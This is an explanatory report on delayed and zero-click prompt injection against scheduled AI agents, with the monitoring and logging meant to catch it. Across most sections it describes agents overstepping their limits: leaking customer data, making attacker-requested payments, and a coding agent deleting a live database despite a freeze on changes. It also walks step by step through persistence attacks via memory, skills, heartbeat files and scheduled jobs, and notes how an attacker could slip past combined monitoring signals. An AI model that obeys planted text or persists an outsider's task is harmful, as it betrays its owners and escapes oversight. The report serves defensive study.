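As of early December 2026, no public first-hand report appears to describe a real attack in which a timer started the agent and a stranger's text then led it to cause harm. The nearest published case is a demonstration in HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw*, in which a web page led OpenClaw to write an attacker's instructions into its own heartbeat file and then wait for further orders.

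*OpenClaw AI Agent Exploited Through Hidden Contact Prompts and Social Engineering* (Lucas) describes tests in which researchers used a single believable email to get OpenClaw to forward passwords and customer data to an outside address. The US non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the most common techniques in its investigations of OpenClaw.

Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes Bob, an agent that runs on a schedule with real credentials. Coding agents like Bob automatically read certain instruction files in any project they open. Workloft says that in late October the security company JFrog reported 42 code repositories containing hostile instruction files. Workloft now scans new and changed instruction files every day, but does not report that any of them misled Bob.

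The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that scheduled agents are safe. An attacker who can start an agent by writing to it doesn't need to find one that runs on a schedule. Public reports also often omit what started a run, and the owner of an unattended agent may never discover a problem. The Cline attack became public because it ended in a release that anyone could inspect. An agent that emailed out a customer list would leave no such public trace.

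### Hostile text on live websites

Two large studies in 2026 searched archived web pages for text aimed at AI agents. One, published by Google in April, covered Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google used a program to find phrases typical of such text and its Gemini model to assess whether each was out of place on its page, and people then checked the results. Most of the genuine examples were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to guide AI summaries or keep AI systems away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude experiments by individual site owners.

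Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be only a few pages. The archive also excludes private mailboxes and most social media.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches by hand or in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written 80.6% of these injections, and visitors had left only 1.8% in places such as comment sections. When the researchers added examples from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

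The earlier yearly calculation assumed that 1% of an agent's runs encounter hostile text, which is far higher than the rate in this collection. An hourly agent that read one random page from the collection per run would have about a 7% chance of encountering any injection in a year, and the injection would probably be harmless. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, but they are still rare.

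Agents don't pick pages at random, however, and an attacker can push a hostile page up the search results. Both studies also started by searching for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. This partly explains why Khodayari and colleagues classed 99% of their examples as direct attempts to override the task. Such a search would miss subtler wording like EchoLeak's. It can also turn up harmless text. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on web attacks by asking AI agents not to follow the examples.

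Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials across 13 models to test whether the injections they had found worked. Models asked to summarise a page followed the hidden text in at most 8% of trials, a peak reached by smaller models given the page as plain text. When the page kept some of its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A summarising model can't pay anyone or send an email, so these rates measure susceptibility rather than harm.

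In July 2026, Zscaler described two campaigns that sought money or trust from agents. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that one used a fake documentation page for a programming library. Hidden text instructed coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings.

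Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four models made the payment. Two rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but neither did when it could compare the site with the real one. According to SC Media, the scammer's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount the page requested. The fake documentation site also tried to deceive human developers, so the payments may not have come from agents.

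The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says that the campaigns caused financial losses, although the only agents known to have paid were Zscaler's own. The attackers and their websites were real. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cline is worded more carefully, saying that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the triage agent.

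### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four new demonstrations by separate research teams over ten days in July 2026. Confirmed cases of harm are rarer, and most have a different cause.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. The reports cover demonstrations on released products, companies' own evaluations, and cases of real harm. They identified 72 incidents with real-world harm. In 62 of these, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database at a time when the customer had forbidden changes.

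The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. They also made a control version of each, removing only the cause named in the report, such as a test program's connection to the live database. Agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1% without it. For all five models, the incidents without an attacker produced more harm than those involving prompt injection. The researchers chose and built these scenarios, so the rates don't show how often either kind of failure happens in ordinary use.

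The reports were often wrong in some detail. The researchers corrected 76 of the 253 records, usually for a number, a date or a model's name, and two conflicted with their own sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

Most of the 62 incidents without an attacker probably don't meet the definition of zero-click, because the agent made the mistake on its own initiative. The other ten harmful incidents had an attacker. Some of those attacks may not have used injected text, and a person may have started some of the runs, so the collection contains at most ten zero-click incidents in which an attacker did real harm.

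## Incidents that begin long after the text arrived

The unauthorised Cline release came almost three weeks after the hostile title appeared on the project's repository, because somebody kept a stolen token and used it later. An agent can create a similar delay without further effort from the attacker. If it saves part of a tool output, that text can enter the context of later runs, even after someone has deleted the original email or web page.

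Suppose the bicycle firm lets its agent keep notes. In March, the agent reads an email claiming that the firm now copies all order confirmations to an outside bookkeeper, and it saves the claim as a fact. The agent sends nothing unusual during that run. In April, a timer starts the agent with a fresh context, the program adds the saved notes to it, and the agent copies a customer's confirmation to the outside address. The log of the April run contains an ordinary order and a note in the agent's own words.

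*MemHarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for such attacks, gives a similar example. An agent writes the expense summary its user asked for, but names the wrong company as the recipient because of a rule it saved in an earlier session. The user has little reason to check a task that the agent appears to have completed.

### Ways for text to outlive a run

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for outside text to enter an agent's long-term memory:

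1. The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
2. The agent's built-in instructions tell it to save useful information, and the model judges that the text qualifies.
3. The program condenses a long session into a summary, and the text survives in it.
4. The agent turns a task it has just finished into a skill, and a step that the text suggested becomes part of the procedure.

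Only the first needs anything that looks like an instruction. In the fourth, the agent wrote the skill itself, so the owner has no outside author to check, unlike with the installed skills in Wang and colleagues' audit. Hermes can also revise its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that it treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so later revisions build on the hostile step.

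An agent can also leave text in an ordinary file that another program may read, or in a scheduled job that a timer will start. Demonstrations such as HiddenLayer's on OpenClaw, and test tasks in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), have used heartbeats or recurring jobs to keep an outsider's instructions running after the original session ended.

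### Storage and separation

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies delayed attacks by where the text is stored when it takes effect and how far the later action is separated from the text's arrival. The action may happen in a later session, through a different channel, towards a different person (one of the owner's contacts), or in a different program from the agent. The grid shows the combinations the paper discusses, with a dash for those it leaves out.

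| Where the text is stored | Same channel, same session | Same channel, later session | Different channel | Different person | Different program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the current session | Ordinary prompt injection | Ruled out by definition | – | – | – |
| Long-term memory | Ruled out by definition | Memory poisoning | A note from an email causes a leak during a later request | – | – |
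| Skill the agent wrote | Ruled out by definition | – | A skill from a group chat acts in the owner's private session | – | – |
| File | Ruled out by definition | – | – | – | A web guide alters a file that the owner's command line runs at startup |
| Scheduled job | Ruled out by definition | – | – | – | A tip from an email becomes a job that reports to a stranger |

Earlier research had focused on ordinary injection and memory poisoning. The other four entries are Maloyan and Namiot's own scenarios, some more speculative than others. The group-chat attack works only if the owner has changed a default setting, and Maloyan and Namiot had not confirmed that OpenClaw would let the agent edit the startup file.

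The grid simplifies by recording only the last place where the text was stored, although the email tip passes through the agent's memory before it becomes a job. Its columns also overlap, since one attack can cross to another channel, person and program at once.

Incidents are harder to investigate when the harmful action is separated from the hostile text that caused it. In an ordinary injection, the log of a single run contains both. If the action comes in a later session, the investigator needs two logs and a way to connect them. If another program carries out the action, the agent's logs may not record it.

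### The scheduled-job scenario

Maloyan and Namiot worked through the email tip in most detail, checking the steps against OpenClaw's source code as it stood on 27 April 2026:

1. A stranger sends the owner an email with a harmless-sounding tip about a daily health check. It includes a web address that the stranger controls.
2. The agent summarises the email in its memory and keeps the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
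4. The agent finds the note and calls the scheduling tool, giving the stranger's address as the place to send the job's results.
5. OpenClaw allows only the owner to create scheduled jobs. It accepts this call because it treats it as the owner's, and it allows any ordinary web address as a destination.
6. The scheduler runs the job and delivers the results to the stranger, who has done nothing since sending the email.

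As with Hardy's compiler, a program uses its legitimate authority to act on a detail that someone else supplied. Here the owner's request triggers that action. The owner can see that the agent called the scheduling tool, but not that the address came from the stranger.

Maloyan and Namiot tested step 4 on an unnamed leading reasoning model. They gave it the owner's request, the saved note with OpenClaw's markers around it for outside content, and OpenClaw's standard warning about such content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid call that would have created the job with the stranger's address. In the other trial, it produced an empty call. A two-step version of the test led to the unwanted job in 7 of 10 trials.

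This is good evidence that a warning in the context doesn't reliably prevent the attack, but we can infer little from it about how often the attack would succeed in practice. The results are imprecise even for this one situation. At 95% confidence, 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 99%, and 7 out of 10 with one from about 40% to 89%. Those ranges account only for chance, and a different model, email or request could give a different rate.

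The single-step test also skipped most of the steps at which the attack could fail. A real attacker would need the agent to save the address and the owner to ask for the health check. It also isn't obvious that the model disobeyed anyone, since the owner had asked for the check described in the email and the note offered only one address. Asking the owner about it would have been the safest response. Maloyan and Namiot call their test a smoke probe. They have registered a plan for a larger study, with at least 200 trials per condition, that will also measure their proposed defence.

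### False claims read during a heartbeat

The heartbeat experiments by Zhang and colleagues used posts containing false claims but no hostile instructions. The researchers ran them on MissClaw, an isolated replica of Moltbook, which is a discussion site similar to Reddit whose users are mostly AI agents. They built the replica from Moltbook's open-source code because planting false claims on Moltbook itself would have exposed other people's agents to them.

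The experiment used five OpenClaw agents with personas called Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise and Skeptical, all running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In three of the nine scenarios, a post recommended a version of a software package with a known security flaw. In another three, it recommended the riskier of two fictional cryptocurrency services, and in the last three it praised an academic paper that did not exist. The agent read the post during a heartbeat and later received a related question from its user. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged whether each answer followed the false claim.

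In the first experiment, the researchers asked the question immediately, in the same session. They varied whether a moderator or an ordinary user had written the post, and whether all the comments agreed with it. Agreement mattered more than the moderator's authority. This is a problem because an attacker can fake agreement with a few extra accounts. With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, the Bold agent followed the false claim in 61% of runs and the Skeptical agent in 17%. The average over the five personas was about 47%. Access to web search reduced that average only to 44%, partly because the agents did not always search.

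The second experiment tested whether a false claim would survive into a new session. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks, and the user then asked it to save what it had learned. The wording ranged from a passing hint to an explicit request to review the session and update the memory file. None of these requests mentioned the claim. The researchers then started a new session and asked the question.

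In the third, more realistic experiment, the agent browsed a feed where one post in twenty was false. New harmless posts kept arriving, and OpenClaw trimmed old tool outputs from the context as usual. The table gives results without web search.

| Request to save | One post: claim saved | One post: claim followed in new session | Mixed feed: claim saved | Mixed feed: claim followed in new session |
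|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to update the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The top row is a control. When the agents saved nothing, they never gave the wrong answer in the new session, so the later errors almost certainly came from memory. Web search helped more here than in the first experiment. Under the strongest request, it cut the share of wrong answers from 75.6% to 42.2% after a single post, and from 17.8% to 11.1% after the mixed feed.

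The mixed feed is the better guide to ordinary use, and its figures are much lower than the 76% highlighted in the study's summary. They are also rough. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row, one for each pairing of persona and scenario, so the drop from 17.8% for the polite request to 13.3% for the direct instruction would be a difference of two runs. With zero saves in 45 runs, the true rate at which an agent saves a claim unprompted could still be as high as about 7%. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can also tell the agent to save lasting memories just before it condenses a long session, without any request from the user.

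Using one model as both agent and judge could hide errors that the model doesn't recognise. But the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts by hand, and many verdicts depended on something simple, such as which version number the answer recommended. A more serious limitation is that every agent ran on the same small model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which has since changed.

### How a claim loses its source

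While an agent is reading a forum post, its context records that the text came from a forum, but the note it writes afterwards may contain only the post's claim. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering", because the agent later presents a stranger's statement as its own knowledge. They compare it to a well-known failure of human memory, in which people remember a claim but forget that they heard it from someone unreliable.

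When an agent looks something up for a user, it often includes a link with the answer, so the user can judge the site. A claim recalled from memory usually has no link. According to Dash and colleagues, the agents they examined had no robust way to track where a memory came from, and the prompts for summarising a session typically had no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

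Some agents discard the source of each message before the model summarises the conversation. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined how nine coding agents summarise long sessions. Five of them first turn the whole conversation into plain text, in which an outsider's words can pass for the user's. In tests on these five, a false approval planted in outside material appeared in the summary as the user's statement 87% to 100% of the time. This never happened in the other four, which store each message's role separately from its text. A more capable model would not solve the problem in the first five, because the program has already discarded the information the model would need.

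A claim can also gain authority when it loses its source. OpenClaw loads its memory files at the start of a session alongside the owner's instructions, and nothing marks them as less authoritative. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, tested the effect by adding a harmless note to the agent's memory, which said that documents should include a short review of risks and assumptions. They then set 30 office tasks that did not ask for a review. The agent added one in 14 of the tasks, and in none when the note was absent. It left the review out when the user told it to. The agent therefore gave the note less weight than the user's current request, but a run started by a timer has no current request that could override the note.

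Turning text into a skill hides its origin even more thoroughly. In *SkillJack* (2026), a safety check flagged 98.5% of the hostile task records that the researchers gave to a system called SkillX, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX wrote from them. The skills still produced the harmful behaviour in 56.2% of tests. Of the attacks that worked through a skill, 80.0% still worked after the original records were deleted.

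### From saved text to later actions

A saved note does harm only if the agent later retrieves and acts on it. Dash and colleagues measured saving and later use separately in OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the hostile content in 34% of cases, and the saved content then influenced a later session 17% of the time. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. With each type of attack weighted equally, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes succeeded at both stages. Hermes saves more readily and loads its saved memory into every new session, which also makes it better at remembering useful things.

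Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They added hostile text to one tool output at the start of each of 93 task sequences, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work.

| Memory system | Saved at least part of the text | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Sequences with at least one later harmful action |
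|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

When the researchers refined the text for each system, the figures in the last column rose to between 30% and 71%. The hostile text also spread to entries written or altered after the first session. Those entries supplied at least one copy in 18% to 40% of the later tasks where the agent retrieved the text, depending on the system. An owner who finds and deletes the original note may therefore leave copies behind.

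The attack was weaker when the memory was already full of ordinary material. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 past conversations, then repeated the test with longer sequences of mixed tasks. The refined text led to a harmful action in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But a low rate per task can still add up over a sequence, and with Memora, 45% of the sequences contained at least one harmful action.

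It seems to matter little whether a person was present when the agent first read the text. Ma and colleagues planted false routing rules and sources in emails, chat posts, a forum and a marketplace listing, then gave OpenClaw a harmless task in a new session. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 50 of 60 trials when a user had started the session in which it read the planted text, and in 47 of 60 when that session had started on a schedule.

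### Which of these actions are zero-click?

The harm in most of these experiments does not count as a zero-click action, because a user asked for something just before it. In the heartbeat study, the agent made the false claim in answer to a user's question, and the result was bad advice that the user could still reject.

The scheduled-job scenario is harder to classify. The owner asked for the job, so creating it was not zero-click. But a timer starts each run, and nobody approves each delivery of the results to the stranger. A delivery is zero-click if the owner wanted only a health check and never saw the address, but not if the owner had read the email and accepted its details, because that would have authorised the destination.

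The definition requires that the standing instruction did not specify the action, but in the next run, a saved task looks just like a standing instruction. Only text that the owner wrote or knowingly accepted should count as a standing instruction. Otherwise, an attacker could make any action authorised by getting the agent to save it first. By this rule, the agent's April email in the case of the bicycle firm's bookkeeper was zero-click, although the agent was following its own notes.

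In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a case that meets all three conditions. They used Nanobot, a small open-source agent that works much like OpenClaw. While doing an ordinary task for its user, the agent read text proposing a new entry for its heartbeat file. The researchers then woke the agent five times in fresh sessions, using the standard heartbeat prompt and no user request. The table shows how many of the 30 attacks reached each stage.

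| Model | Agent saved the hostile task | Agent carried it out at the first wake-up | Agent carried it out at the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 |

The models differed greatly in whether they saved the task, but once it was in the file, they nearly all carried it out. That finding is based on one attack for GPT-5.4 and three for Claude. Nanobot's heartbeat prompt also instructs the agent to execute each saved task exactly as written, without asking for confirmation, so there is little reason for the model not to comply. The results were steady over five wake-ups, which is not surprising because the file did not change and the researchers had set the models to vary their responses as little as possible.

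Saving changes the earlier arithmetic of repetition, in which each success caused one harmful action. Let $r$ be the chance that a run saves a hostile task, and suppose that every later run carries it out until someone removes it. Over $n$ runs, the expected number of harmful runs after the one that saved the task is

$$E = n - \frac{1 - (1 - r)^n}{r}$$

For an hourly agent with the earlier 1 in 10,000 chance per run, a saved task leaves the probability of at least one success in a year at 58% but raises the expected number of harmful runs from about 0.9 to about 2,900. This worst case assumes that nobody notices all year, but it shows why it is important to find a saved task quickly.

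The agent is unlikely to find the task on its own. Xu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3 that they could inspect their memory and heartbeat files and remove anything suspicious. None removed or corrected any entry in the five later rounds.

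## What monitoring records and checks during a run

Xu and colleagues found that agents rarely remove hostile text from their own files, so a person or another program has to find the incident. A monitor can keep a record for an investigator to read afterwards and check each tool call before it runs.

### What the record must contain

To confirm a zero-click incident, an investigator has to establish that nobody asked for the run, that nobody approved the action, and that a tool output, not the standing instruction, specified the action. The table lists the information needed and shows it for the run in which the bicycle firm's agent leaked the customer list.

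| What to record | In the 10:00 run | What the investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger and its author | A timer that the firm set | Whether a person had asked for the run |
| The standing instruction in force | Handle new orders: check stock, update the record, reply | Whether the firm had authorised the second email |
| Every tool call with its arguments | Six calls; the last two fetch all customers and email them to an outside address | That anything had gone wrong |
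| Every tool output with its source | Two emails and their senders | Why the agent made the last two calls |
| The identity used | The agent's own login for mail and records | Whether the agent or someone with a stolen password sent the list |
| Approvals | Standing approval of all four tools, none for these calls | Whether an employee had agreed to the message |
| Writes to memory or schedules | None | Whether the hostile text could act again in a later run |

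If monitoring doesn't record the arguments of each tool call, the firm can't see the incident, because the agent uses the records tool and the email sender in every ordinary run. If monitoring records the arguments but not the mailbox reader's output, the firm can see the leak but not its cause, because a hostile email, a faulty tool and a mistake by the model would all produce the same six calls. The firm might then replace the model and leave the email in the mailbox for the next run to read.

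An investigator can sometimes check the source afterward, but it may have changed by then, as the hostile title on Cline's repository had.

In the invented bookkeeper incident, the memory field is the crucial one because it would let the investigator trace the April run back to the March run that saved the note.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions that an investigator can recover. For example, if a log records a database call but omits the query and the result, it covers the call, but an investigator can't recover it. The paper also proves a result about rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". If a rule depends on a field that the log never records, no program can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

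Two of the three conditions for a zero-click incident require that something did not happen, so monitoring needs to distinguish events that did not happen from events that were not recorded. An empty approval field, for example, could mean that nobody approved the call or that the program doesn't log approvals. Nian and colleagues treat the general problem as open and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. A firm can apply the same idea to approvals by having the program write "none" or "standing approval" beside every call.

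Monitoring should also record blocked attempts. In another example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a modified version. A log of completed calls would show only the approved email, not the attempt to get around the policy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging system, therefore stores the call the model proposed separately from the command that ran.

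### What ordinary logs leave out

Many developers record what their software does with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as they stood in April 2026, recommend recording each tool's name. Developers have to opt in to record the tool's arguments and result. By default, the bicycle firm's trace would list the tools in this order: mailbox reader, stock lookup, records tool, email sender, records tool, email sender. Two genuine orders for the same product could produce the same sequence.

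The standard also has no dedicated field for an approval or for the author of a tool's output. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which cover the run as a whole, have no field for what triggered the run. A developer can add custom fields, but another firm's monitoring software can't interpret them. OpenTelemetry was still developing these conventions and has since moved them to a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice, so newer versions may differ. Other formats also have gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found few formats that represent tool outputs, memory writes and outside effects together.

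There are good reasons to record little by default. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, privacy rules and the need to restrict who can read the content. A full log of the bicycle firm's leak would contain a second copy of the customer list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log itself becomes a valuable target. It also calls the links between inputs and later actions the most expensive part to record and search at scale.

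OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference in the trace. *Agent Flight Recorder* records a hash of each source, a short fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that an email still in the mailbox is the one the agent read. If someone has deleted the email, the hash can't be used to recover its text, so the firm should keep at least the outside text that preceded a consequential action.

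OpenClaw records much more than OpenTelemetry does by default. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared the disk before and after each action they carried out. The session transcript held every tool call with its arguments and an identifier linking the call to its output. Separate files held the scheduled jobs and their run history. These records would probably be enough for an incident like the customer-list leak.

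But Gruber and Hilgert found gaps that matter more in delayed incidents:

- OpenClaw did not store the exact context that the model had read before a call. An investigator has to reconstruct it from the transcript and from memory files that may have changed since.
- The record of which files OpenClaw had added to the system prompt was sometimes missing, or described only the latest run.
- The transcript recorded the agent's own edits to its memory, but not edits that anyone made outside the agent's tools.
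- OpenClaw deleted runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it next started. Those logs could show which tools the model had available, so an owner who looked into a Friday-night run on Monday might be too late.
- When the agent delegated work to a temporary helper agent, its request appeared in the helper's transcript under the role "user". A hurried reader could conclude that a person had asked for the work.

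Researchers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models and recording it raises privacy and contractual problems. Gruber and Hilgert found summaries of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning informative, but point out that investigators see only what the model's provider chooses to release. Recorded reasoning can suggest where to look, but it is weak evidence of what caused an action, because the hostile text may have shaped both the action and the model's explanation of it.

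A record is also worth little if the agent, or an intruder using the agent, can rewrite it. Nian and colleagues rank protection from none, through append-only logs and hash-chained entries, to digitally signed records that an outsider can verify. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident protection. Delay is a poor reason to leave it out, because in their tests, checking each call before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

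### Signals from a job that repeats

A scheduled job does roughly the same thing at every run, so a monitor can use its past runs as a baseline. A person's requests to a chatbot vary far more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests comparing the order of an agent's tool calls, their arguments and the resources they reach with what is normal for that agent. The bicycle firm could use several signals based on this comparison, each with its own typical false alarm.

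| Signal | Would it have flagged the leak? | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that this job has never used | No, the job uses all four tools | An unusual order needs a tool the firm added months ago |
| A recipient the agent has never written to | Yes | Every new customer |
| An address that first appeared in a tool output | Yes | Every new customer, and every old one if the monitor looks only at the current run |
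| More customer records than usual | Yes | A chain of shops orders for all its branches |
| A change to a schedule during the run | No, the schedule stayed the same | The agent sets a reminder to check a late delivery |

How useful a signal is depends on the agent's job. If an agent emails a health summary to the same engineers every morning, a new recipient would be alarming because the agent has no reason to write to anyone else. For an agent that answers customers, new recipients are normal.

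The firm could narrow the address signal by ignoring replies to the sender and flagging only addresses found in the body of an email. That would catch the leak in the original trace but miss the Copilot Studio demonstration, in which the agent sent its data back to the person who had written to it. Combining signals works better here, because an email to a new recipient in a run that also read hundreds of customer records should be very rare in legitimate business. An attacker who asked for one record at a time would still evade the combined check.

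An attack can also become part of the baseline. When the agent first copies an order confirmation to the false bookkeeper, the address is unusual, but after a month of copies it is part of the job's normal behaviour. If the monitor keeps updating the baseline automatically, the best chance of catching the attack is on the first day. The firm can avoid this by requiring a person to approve any new recipient before it is added to the baseline, though this takes more work.

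Microsoft's Entra ID Protection applies a version of this idea by monitoring the accounts that agents use to sign in. Microsoft says the product learns an agent's normal activity and flags access to unfamiliar resources, jumps in sign-ins, and failed attempts to reach forbidden resources. All of these detections are "offline", so they come too late to stop the call that triggered them. They would probably also have missed the bicycle firm's leak, because the agent used its usual account to reach its usual mailbox and records. Detecting such a leak requires a monitor that examines the arguments of individual tool calls.

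### Defender's check on a Copilot Studio agent

Microsoft's security product, Defender, can examine those arguments before an agent built in Copilot Studio acts. Microsoft explains the check with an invented finance agent that processes everything sent to a company's invoice mailbox. The agent can create or update a customer record, send a confirmation to the sender, and search a finance policy file the company has uploaded. Its owner has told it to handle only invoices and basic finance questions.

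A stranger sends an email that looks like an invoice but also contains hidden instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and send it to the stranger. The check then works as follows:

1. The email arrives and starts a run, with no employee involved.
2. The model follows the hidden instructions and adds a search of the company's knowledge to its plan.
3. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends Defender the planned action, the search terms, the outputs of earlier steps and context from the triggering email.
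4. Defender assesses the purpose and destination of the action and replies with "allow" or "block".
5. Here Defender blocks the search, so the agent never retrieves the information.
6. Copilot Studio notes the block in the agent's activity history, and Defender raises an alert that it classes as informational.

Microsoft wrote this scenario to illustrate its product and gives no detection or false-alarm rate with it. Still, the design addresses a weakness of many human approvals, since Defender receives the text that came before the action as well as the action. Without that text, a search of company knowledge prompted by an outsider's invoice would look harmless.

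Other security companies can connect their own checkers to the same interface. Microsoft's published request format requires the message, the tool and its input values. Earlier tool outputs, the model's stated reason for the call, the user and the trigger are optional. The trigger field holds only an identifier and the name of a data format, so a checker has to find an email's author in the message text, which may not include it.

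A checker may also analyse only part of what it receives. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* analyses only the tool's name and input values, although Copilot Studio also sends it the conversation. It could stop an email that contains a customer list if the owner has a rule against sending such data, but it could not detect that a supplier's new account number came from an unsolicited email rather than the company's records.

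The checker has one second to reply. If it is late or returns an error, Copilot Studio runs the call by default. Administrators can block the call instead, and *Control 1.8*, a governance guide for financial firms, recommends that setting for agents that teams or customers use. The default makes some sense in a chat, where blocking calls whenever the checker fails would leave people waiting. Blocking is less disruptive for unattended work, because an invoice that arrives at night can usually wait until morning.

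The check also applies only to agents whose model plans its own steps. Copilot Studio skips it for "classic" agents, which follow conversation flows that a developer laid out.

For agents on a person's own computer, Microsoft says Defender can scan the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response afterwards. Scanning the response could catch a hostile email before the model chooses its next action. Microsoft's *defender news* announced in November 2026 that this protection was generally available on Windows for agents including Claude Code and OpenClaw.

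### Who receives the warning?

When Defender blocks a Copilot Studio agent, the agent stops, and according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the user learns that their message was blocked. In the invoice scenario, no user is present, and the only other party is the person who sent the email. If the system notified the sender, an attacker would learn that the attempt had failed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacking model used this kind of feedback to improve its emails.

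The other warning goes to the Defender portal, where a company's security staff can see it, but only if a separate connection to Microsoft 365 is in place. Without that connection, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but no alerts appear in the portal. *Control 1.8*, which its publisher last checked against the product in May 2026, adds that blocked prompts did not consistently appear in the data that analysts search for signs of attack. Defender could therefore block an attack without the company knowing about it.

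Even when an alert arrives, it may reach the wrong person. A small firm may have no security analyst, and an analyst who can recognise an attack may not know whether the finance agent ever has reason to search the policy file for a customer. The employee who wrote the standing instruction does know, but may never open the Defender portal.

Blocking a call without a useful warning also causes practical problems. The run stops, perhaps with legitimate invoices still unprocessed. If the hostile email stays in the mailbox, the next scheduled run may read it and stop too. The owner may first hear of the problem from a supplier who hasn't been paid. A better system would set the email aside, continue the rest of the work, and send a named person a record of the blocked call and the text that preceded it.

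*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that derives rules from the user's task before the agent reads any outside text, then asks the user to confirm them. It allows calls that match the rules, blocks forbidden ones and asks the user about the rest. On three sets of attacks through web pages and local content, it raised the share of attacks stopped from at least 92.78% to 100% for all five models tested. Against hostile skills, the average share rose from 56.67% to 86.67%.

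The owner of a scheduled job could confirm such rules once, when writing the standing instruction. But nobody would be there during a run to decide the doubtful calls, so the test results may not apply to unattended runs.

### Most alarms will be false

Hostile calls are rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has about 670 agents that run hourly and make five tool calls per run, or about 80,000 calls a day. Suppose also that one call in 100,000 is hostile, or 0.8 a day, and that the monitor detects 95% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

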